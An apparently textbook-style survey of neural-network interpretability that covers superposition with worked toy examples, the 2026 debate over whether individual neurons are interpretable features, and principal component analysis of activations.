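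A related theorem compares a network with the process that generated its data, instead of with another network. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) presents the theorem, which Reizinger and colleagues proved. In the theorem's setting, hidden variables, grouped in clusters, produce images or other data through an unknown nonlinear process, and a network with a linear final layer learns to classify the data. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the activation vector before that layer is a linear function of the hidden variables.

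This would explain why features have directions at all, but the assumptions are demanding. Training must find the global optimum, the data must follow the cluster model, and there must be exactly as many hidden variables as dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that superposition violates the last assumption. Even where the theorem applies, the linear map is unknown, and finding it is the same problem as finding the feature directions.

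### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition. Their network compresses the strengths of d features into a vector h with fewer than d entries, and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is feature i's writing direction, and the network also uses it as the reading direction. Each strength fᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over inputs of

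I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f̂₂)² + … + I_d(f_d − f̂_d)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best network with m dimensions represents the m most important features and ignores the rest, however rarely the features occur. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, along directions that were not all perpendicular. With two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the feature directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

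The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. Shi and colleagues give the features opposite writing directions, 1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The network estimates them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, both estimates are correct except when both features are present. The features then cancel and both estimates are zero, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead gives the dimension to one feature and always estimates the other as zero, the error is p. When p is 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because a linear readout of the shared dimension explains only half of each feature's variance at any level of sparsity.

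Whether sharing is better than dropping a feature also depends on importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance I, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p² and dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip. Sharing is better only when p is below I/(1 + I). If p and I are both 0.1, dropping the second feature is slightly better, with a loss of 0.010 compared with 0.011 for sharing.

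Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity in trained networks of this size and found similarly sharp boundaries between networks that ignored the extra feature, those that stored it in superposition and those that gave it the whole dimension.

With more features, the outcome depends mostly on inputs that contain only one feature. If 20 independent features are each present 1% of the time, about 91% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. On such an input, the estimate of an absent feature is wrong only if that feature's writing direction has a positive overlap (dot product) with the present feature's, because ReLU turns negative values into zero. This error is called interference. A negative bias b can also remove small positive interference, but it lowers the estimates of features that are present.

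In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these pressures tended to arrange features into separate groups with regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, a feature in an opposite pair has half a dimension to itself, and one in a pentagon has two fifths. They suspect that this regularity is partly specific to the toy model, and consider it very unclear how much of it generalises to real networks.

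The vector h in the toy model has no privileged basis, because rotating all the writing directions together leaves their overlaps, and therefore the loss, unchanged. So the toy model explains why a network might have more feature directions than axes, but it gives no reason for any of them to lie along an axis or off one.

### A third feature in the running example

Now suppose the two-dimensional example has a third feature C, perhaps "the text is a question", with writing direction (−0.96, 0.28). Like A and B, it is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when present. The three features are now in superposition, and their overlaps are:

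- A with B: 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × (−0.96) = −0.35
- A with C: 0.8 × (−0.96) + 0.6 × 0.28 = −0.60
- B with C: 0.28 × (−0.96) + (−0.96) × 0.28 = −0.54

The table gives the projections onto the three writing directions, before and after ReLU.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Activation vector | Projections for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.9% | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
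| A | 8.1% | (0.80, 0.60) | 1, −0.35, −0.60 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 8.1% | (0.28, −0.96) | −0.35, 1, −0.54 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 8.1% | (−0.96, 0.28) | −0.60, −0.54, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.9% | (1.08, −0.36) | 0.65, 0.65, −1.14 | 0.65, 0.65, 0 |
| A and C | 0.9% | (−0.16, 0.88) | 0.40, −0.89, 0.40 | 0.40, 0, 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.9% | (−0.68, −0.68) | −0.95, 0.46, 0.46 | 0, 0.46, 0.46 |
| all three | 0.1% | (0.12, −0.08) | 0.05, 0.11, −0.14 | 0.05, 0.11, 0 |

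When one feature is present, ReLU removes all the interference, so the readings are exact. When two are present, their readings are too low but still positive, and the reading for the absent feature is zero. The method misses a feature only when all three are present, which happens on one input in a thousand.

This depends on all the overlaps being negative. If C had the opposite writing direction, (0.96, −0.28), its overlap with A would be +0.60, so an input with only C would give a reading of 0.60 for A. Removing this false reading would take a bias of −0.60, which would also reduce a true reading of 1 to 0.40.

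Varying strengths can also make the features impossible to recover. With A at 0.90, B at 0.85 and C at 1, their contributions add up to zero (to two decimal places). The activation vector is then the same as when no feature is present, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

### How many features can be active at once

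*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows when this kind of readout succeeds. Features are either 0 or 1, and ReLU(WᵀWf + b) only has to be positive for the features that are present and zero for the rest.

Suppose up to k features may be present, in any combination. An absent feature may be read as present if its k largest positive overlaps add up, and a present feature may be missed if its k − 1 largest negative overlaps cancel it. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature, the combined size of all these positive and negative overlaps is less than the squared length of the feature's writing direction.

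In the example, every writing direction has length 1 and no overlap is positive. For k = 2, the largest sum is 0.60, so the readout works for any pair. For k = 3, the sum for C is 0.60 + 0.54 = 1.14, so the readout fails for C, which vanishes in the last row of the table.

For large networks, the number of features that can be active at once depends on whether the readout must work for every combination or only for typical ones. With m dimensions and writing directions spread as evenly as possible, the readout works for every combination of up to roughly √m features. If features occur at random and independently, it works with high probability for up to roughly m/log d active features. This limit is much higher because positive and negative interference mostly cancel in a random combination, while in the worst combination all the interference has the same sign.

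One of their illustrations has 50 features in 25 dimensions. Their formula guarantees that the readout can correctly identify any three active features, but not every set of four. In the illustration, the readout correctly identifies six.

These results prove that a network could use superposition with a very simple readout, but not that training finds suitable directions. They also assume that features are all-or-nothing and independent, and real features are neither.

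### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition forces neurons to respond to several features, but a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, so not every polysemantic neuron is evidence of superposition.

The simplest is that the feature directions do not line up with the axes, as in the running example before the addition of C. A layer with ReLU gives training some incentive to avoid this, but sometimes a mixture is useful for the computation. A network can calculate the product of two numbers from the identity

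xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

by using some neurons to approximate the first square and others to approximate the second. A researcher who varies x and y separately would find that each neuron responds to both. One could also say that x + y and x − y are the real features, so whether these neurons are polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature.

A network might also represent features nonlinearly, as in the onion representations of small recurrent networks, where a unit's activation depends on both a token and its position. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises a broader problem with describing features by directions alone. Scaling a layer's activations preserves their direction but can switch neurons in later layers on or off.

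In an extreme case, the network might not represent any meaningful features. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of 1,024 memorised images its own arbitrary code. Each neuron would be on for 512 images with nothing in common, and no direction would correspond to a property that a group of images shares. Mathematicians use such codes to prove how much a network can store, but their constructions often need weights so extreme that ordinary training is unlikely to find them. If trained networks use such codes at all, they are more likely to do so when they have to memorise a lot of unrelated data.

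Training can also put several features on one neuron by accident. Shi and colleagues describe how Lecomte and colleagues studied this in networks with at least as many neurons as features. When the weights are randomly set at the start of training, one neuron may happen to be the best starting point for more than one feature. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep those features on the same neuron even though other neurons are free. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. Shi and colleagues conclude that we can't tell why features are mixed from polysemantic responses alone.

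Some neurons may only appear polysemantic. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may just detect the word rather than represent two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in measurements of polysemanticity and introduces a way to measure it in individual MLP neurons.

So we cannot establish superposition by counting polysemantic neurons. We need evidence that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and to get that evidence we need a way to find the features.

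### Two early experiments on neurons and random directions

If the neuron basis has no special role, neurons should be no more interpretable than random directions. Two well-known experiments on image networks tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on photographs. From images that the network had not seen in training, they picked those that most strongly activated a given neuron. They then did the same for random directions, picking the images whose activation vectors had the largest projections onto a given direction.

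In both cases, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common with one another as those for a neuron. For example, one neuron in the digit network responded to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons. But they judged the images by eye, showed only a few examples and reported no counts.

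Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels for many concepts, such as a lamp, a texture or a colour. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the labelled regions. The score was the area in both regions divided by the area in either. A neuron counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but human raters accepted 71% of the resulting labels for interpretable neurons in the layer used in the paper's later rotation experiment, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

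They then applied a random rotation to the activation vectors of that layer, a 256-unit layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly, so the drop must come from the choice of axes. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

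The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few inputs with the highest projections, which can make a mixed direction seem to represent one thing. In the running example, before C is added, the 10% of inputs with the highest values of coordinate 1 all contain feature A. Someone who saw only these inputs would call coordinate 1 a detector of French text and miss its weaker response to cooking. The score used by Bau and colleagues is stricter, because a direction scores poorly if it responds to only a small part of the area showing a concept. The direction must also match a concept on a fixed list, whereas a person looking at ten similar images can always invent a description that fits them.

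About a fifth as many concepts had a detector after the rotation as before it, so some random directions are interpretable by the stricter measure too. The networks and layers also differed, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Bau and colleagues provide the better evidence, which supports the idea that element-wise functions such as ReLU encourage features to align with neurons. But their comparison with a random rotation shows only that the neuron basis is better than an arbitrary one, not that it is the best available. Klindt and colleagues report that in their earlier work on image networks, suitable linear combinations of neurons were on average more interpretable than individual neurons.

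## How well single neurons serve as features

Bau and colleagues found that neurons in an image network matched human concepts far more often than random directions did. Early tests on language models gave much worse results, and many researchers stopped treating neurons as the units to interpret. In 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

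Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons of a small one-layer language model on a rubric from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Entries of a sparse dictionary for the same model scored much higher. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what activates each neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. Even by their most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

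Neurons also did worse than other directions in image networks. In three online experiments with 481 participants, directions from learned dictionaries did better than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which activation vectors vary most. The principal components reflected the network's function more completely and were easier to understand. These results are compatible with those of Bau and colleagues, who compared neurons only with rotated versions of the same axes.

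Dictionaries have an advantage in such comparisons because their training favours having few entries active at once, which tends to make each entry easier to describe. But a dictionary only approximates the activation vectors, whereas a neuron is part of the network itself and its activation is exact.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers often want to trace a circuit, the set of units through which a model produces a behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. One argument for using dictionaries of features, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders, is that a behaviour might involve only a few dictionary entries but many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

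They select the neurons in a circuit by gradient-based attribution. Let y measure the behaviour, for example the score of "are" minus the score of "is", and let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i. The simplest estimate of this kind for the effect of switching the neuron off is

change in y ≈ −aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

where the derivative ∂y/∂aᵢ is the rate at which y changes with the activation. Measuring the effect directly would take a separate run for every neuron, and Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 458,752 of them. A single backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives at once. The estimate is only reliable when y changes roughly in proportion to the activation, so researchers still need interventions to confirm the result.

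Sparse circuits make neurons practical to work with, but each neuron may still have more than one meaning. For example, fifty neurons might account for a model's choice of "are", and each might do something unrelated on other inputs.

### A second look at the image evidence

Cammarata helped produce the early evidence that networks represent unrelated features with the same neurons. He now works at the company Goodfire and argues that he and others misread that evidence. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

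Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Olah found in the same network in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread over several dog neurons in a later layer. They thought the network was storing "car" in superposition, as a combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it. That explanation requires some later neuron to read the combination, but Cammarata reports that none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

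In the toy model of superposition, overlapping features are useful only because the network can separate them again, so the missing readout is a good reason to stop treating this case as an example of superposition. But dropping it is not evidence that superposition is absent elsewhere.

Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 are a more general test. He added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the network's size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but in the new versions 99–100% were. If these judgements are right, a shortage of neurons cannot have made the original's last layer hard to interpret, because the new versions had no more of them.

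He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks relied on superposition, their neurons should combine unrelated things. Instead, the small networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This fits his view, but it doesn't rule out the toy model, in which a network can also drop features that are not important enough to store. The difference between two kinds of car may be one of these features.

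### One main job per neuron

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Like most current language models, it has gated neurons, which multiply two projections of the incoming vector h:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor of the neuron's activation acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector w to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata treats the two signs, which he calls poles, separately.

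He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Comparing these figures with the 1.7% from 2023 would exaggerate the change, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all differ. In the OpenAI study, a description had to predict a neuron's activations, while the audit checks whether the texts that activate a neuron belong together.

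Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against treating the 90% as precise. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

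Less than a month after the essay, Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues published measurements on another model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether a model depends mainly on strong activations, whether each neuron has few roles, and whether a short description can predict a neuron's behaviour. Goodfire sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the answers. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Tests by outsiders are therefore especially valuable.

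### Strong and weak activations

Whether a neuron seems to respond to a single feature depends on how many of its weak activations one counts. In the running example with three features, an MLP neuron with input weights (1, 0) and a ReLU would output coordinate 1 of the residual stream when that coordinate is positive, and zero otherwise.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Neuron's activation |
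|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9% | 1.08 |
| A only | 8.1% | 0.80 |
| B only | 8.1% | 0.28 |
| all three | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| any other combination | 82.8% | 0 |

Every activation above 0.5 comes from an input with feature A (French text), so with that threshold the neuron detects French text without false positives. Without a threshold, only 53% of the inputs that activate it contain A. Inputs with B alone account for 23% of the neuron's total activation. Whether these activations matter depends on how later layers use them.

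Tigges and colleagues tested this by intervening on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP block consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would lower that probability by about 6% on a typical token. The experiment removed all the weak activations together, so their combined effect is small on average, though it could still be large on a few tokens.

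Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. For a neuron with a rare subject, however, most activations in this range come from text about other things. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If one token in 100,000 came from a text about the Titanic, such texts could supply at most one in 3,000 of the activations in the neuron's top 3%. A threshold set at a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation could exclude far more of the other text. Cammarata is wary of applying any one standard to all neurons.

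### The number of neurons per token

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all of each MLP block. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

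| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone trying to follow a computation, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, nobody could read them all to explain one token. Circuit tracing reduces the problem by selecting the neurons relevant to one behaviour, but low loss on general text requires many more. Neither the share nor the number measures whether a neuron has a single function, and inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

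They also found that the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested, depends on how the neurons are counted and ranked. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

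The router in a mixture-of-experts model may make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert only receives the tokens the router sends to that expert. If those tokens are mostly legal text, the neuron may look like a detector of legal terms without having to distinguish them from anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted. This result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its router depends much less on which token it receives and inneratom-ai has not run the check on it.

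### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. Given only the description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages where the neuron fired.

Using a description to pick out the passages where a neuron fires is fairly easy when the other passages are random text. The description "cars" would separate passages about car windows from almost anything else, even if the neuron responded only to windows. Predictions based on a description can also be highly accurate and still include many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of the others. In 100,000 passages, they would include 95 correct detections and about 5,000 false alarms.

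Two other tests are more demanding. In one, a model had to simulate strong activations token by token from the description. When the neuron was switched off, substituting the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that this kind of repair could undo. In the other, a model used the description to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore identify something that makes the neurons activate, though a neuron could still have other triggers that its description omits.

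The results might also depend on the kind of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and points out that interpretability is most useful for anticipating behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests trying harder material, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that seems to represent one thing in ordinary prose might have a different role in such material. testingthewaters also suggests that any explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

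### What a neuron writes

Most of this evidence concerns what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention the name.

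Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens to interpret the vectors that neurons write. The lens estimates which tokens a vector in the residual stream makes more likely. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. More than 1% of neurons may still have two meanings, depending on the sign of their activation. A gated neuron that writes along a vector w can add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, since the tokens favoured by −w may have nothing to do with those favoured by w.

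Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to using neurons as features. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This weakens the objection that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. The second objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a distributed fact can still be readable from individual neurons.

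In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for practical tasks. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### What counts as one thing

The "John" neuron counts as one feature if we define features by output, since it produces a single name, but as at least two if we define them by concept, since the concepts are a piece of software and a biblical author. This choice of definition also affects most of the figures for neurons.

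Cammarata argues that the number of things a neuron responds to matters less than why they share it. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its training history shows a chain of related extensions, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Superposition, by contrast, would put features in the same neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, whether or not they had anything in common.

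These explanations make different predictions about how a neuron develops, so researchers can test them by following neurons through training. Cammarata did this with the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained network with InceptionV1's original design, and saw them expand into neighbouring concepts. The weakness of this method is that people can find a link between almost any two things. A stricter test would ask judges to rate how well the texts in each set belong together, without telling them which sets activated a neuron and which were assembled at random. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports a related objection from Nanda, who thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly.

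Tigges and colleagues try to avoid judging by topic. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group its activations by these connections and call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. This definition of a mode depends less on an observer's imagination because it is based on what the network does. Researchers still have to decide how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

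### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if each MLP neuron responded to only one feature, the neurons would not form a basis for the residual stream, because there are too many of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each of the 458,752 neurons writes along its own vector. That makes 112 vectors per dimension, while a basis has exactly one. How much each neuron has written can be calculated from its recorded activation, but not from the residual-stream vector alone, because many different combinations of neurons would give the same vector. Attention modules and the token's initial vector also contribute to it.

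The residual stream can therefore be in superposition while the neurons are not. In the running example, suppose an MLP block has three neurons whose input weights are the writing directions of A, B and C. After ReLU, each neuron is active only when its own feature is present, even though the block's input has three features in two dimensions.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little or no superposition in the MLP neurons of well-trained models without spare capacity. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. The extra features would probably not be worth the work of correcting the resulting errors. She also cites a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP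 blocks than there are neurons. If the blocks used superposition to perform more functions than they have neurons, we would expect more components than neurons. But this evidence depends on the method finding all the components.

Even if every neuron represented a single feature, we would still need to search for features in the residual stream separately. For example, an attention module might copy the information that a subject is plural from an earlier token to the current one. That information would then have a direction in the current token's residual stream before any neuron at that token had responded to it.

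## Principal component analysis and directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Pearson introduced in 1901 and Hotelling developed in 1933, is the oldest general method for finding directions in a set of vectors. It finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. These are good candidates for features if a network's activations vary most along the directions that matter most to its computation. PCA is fast and stable, and it needs no labels.

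### How the method works

Given n activation vectors with m entries each, PCA takes four steps:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation vector from every vector.
2. Form the covariance matrix C, which has m rows and m columns. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the centred coordinates i and j, so the diagonal holds each coordinate's variance.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The stretch factor λ is the eigenvalue.
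4. Order the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first. They are the principal components, PC1, PC2 and so on.

The variance of the data along a unit vector v is v · Cv, where C is the covariance matrix, and PC1 is the unit vector that makes this as large as possible. At the maximum, turning v slightly doesn't change the variance to first order. This is only true if Cv points along v, so v must be an eigenvector of C. If its eigenvalue is λ, the variance along v is v · λv = λ. Each later component has the largest variance of all directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

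The first k components also give the most accurate k-dimensional summary of the data. By Pythagoras' theorem, a centred vector's squared length equals the squared length of its projection onto the k components plus the squared error left by the projection. The sum of squared lengths over the data is fixed, so the components that capture the most variance also leave the smallest total squared error.

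Software usually gets the same result from the singular value decomposition (SVD). If the centred vectors are the rows of a matrix X, the SVD writes it as X = USVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values. It follows that

C = XᵀX/n = V(S²/n)Vᵀ

so the columns of V are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by n.

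### The running example

In the example with two features, A and B each have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The covariance matrix has rows (0.0647, 0.0190) and (0.0190, 0.1153). Its eigenvectors are (1, 3)/√10, which accounts for 67.6% of the variance, and (3, −1)/√10, which accounts for 32.4%.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Projection onto PC1 | Projection onto PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 81% | 0 | 0 |
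| A only | 9% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| B only | 9% | −0.82 | 0.57 |
| A and B | 1% | 0 | 1.14 |

PC1 measures 0.82 × (A − B) and PC2 measures 0.57 × (A + B), so neither is a feature. A French text about cooking has the same score on PC1 as a text that is neither French nor about cooking, and a text that is only French has the same score on PC2 as one that is only about cooking. The network has no feature that runs from cooking to French, though someone who looked at the inputs at both ends of PC1 might interpret it as one.

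Reducing the overlap between the writing directions would not help PCA find the features. When two features have equal variance and any overlap other than zero, PCA returns the sum and difference of their writing directions, which are always perpendicular. Even if the features were 91 degrees apart, both components would be about 45 degrees from each feature.

PCA recovers the features exactly if their writing directions are perpendicular and their variances differ. Suppose B's writing direction were (0.6, −0.8) and A varied more than B. PC1 would then be A's writing direction and PC2 would be B's. If A and B varied equally, the axes would be arbitrary, as they were for the evenly spaced days of the week, and would depend on chance differences in the sample.

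When features are not perpendicular, a large difference in variance helps PCA find only the stronger feature's writing direction. If A had ten times B's variance in the original example, PC1 would be about 2 degrees from A's writing direction. PC2 has to be perpendicular to PC1, so it would be more than 20 degrees from B's writing direction, although close to B's reading direction.

PCA also cannot return more components than there are dimensions. With feature C added, it returns only two components for three features, and these explain 55% and 45% of the variance. PC1 happens to be within 5 degrees of C's line but still responds to A and B, and PC2 is at least 27 degrees from all three features' lines.

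Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested PCA on an artificial layer whose structure they knew. Its 28 filters detected striped patterns that differed in frequency, angle and phase. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, while independent component analysis, which does not require perpendicular directions, found all three. They identified these dimensions by looking at generated images. They suggest that PCA missed angle because its directions must be perpendicular, but they did not test this explanation.

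### A recurrent network and an image classifier

Elman (1991) was among the first to apply PCA to a network's activations. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences with nested relative clauses, and used PCA to plot the path of its activation vector as it processed each sentence. The paths reflected grammatical structure. Some of his plots show components 1 and 3, and others show components 1 and 11, so a component with little variance could still be informative. But choosing components by their plots is risky, because the first 11 components alone give 55 pairs, and some might appear to show structure by chance.

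*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet in three ways. One was the number of directions needed to explain 80% of a layer's variance. The first fully connected layer needed 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. PCA cannot need more directions than neurons do, because no other set of perpendicular directions of the same size can capture more variance.

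The second test is better evidence. The researchers removed directions one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured the loss of accuracy. In most layers, removing the top components did more damage than removing the top neurons. High-variance components therefore matter to this network, although removing one also removes more of the activation than removing a single neuron does.

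For the third test, 22 participants saw two series of images for each direction, one in order from low to high and one shuffled, and had to pick the series that changed coherently. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons. But a direction can pass this test without being a feature. PC1 in the running example would pass because it would produce a coherent change from cooking to French.

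### Curated sets of vectors

PCA is often more useful when researchers first remove variation they are not studying. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA in *The Assistant Axis* to study the characters that language models can play. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They collected 1,200 responses per character, discarded those that were out of character, and averaged the activation vectors over all the tokens in the rest.

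They then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 averages per model. Full and partial role-play were averaged separately, so one character could have two averages. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance. PC1 had fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The characters' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models' default assistant persona, which was not part of the PCA, lay near the evaluator and consultant end.

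The later components were less clear. PC2 seemed to run from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma, and PC3 differed even more between models.

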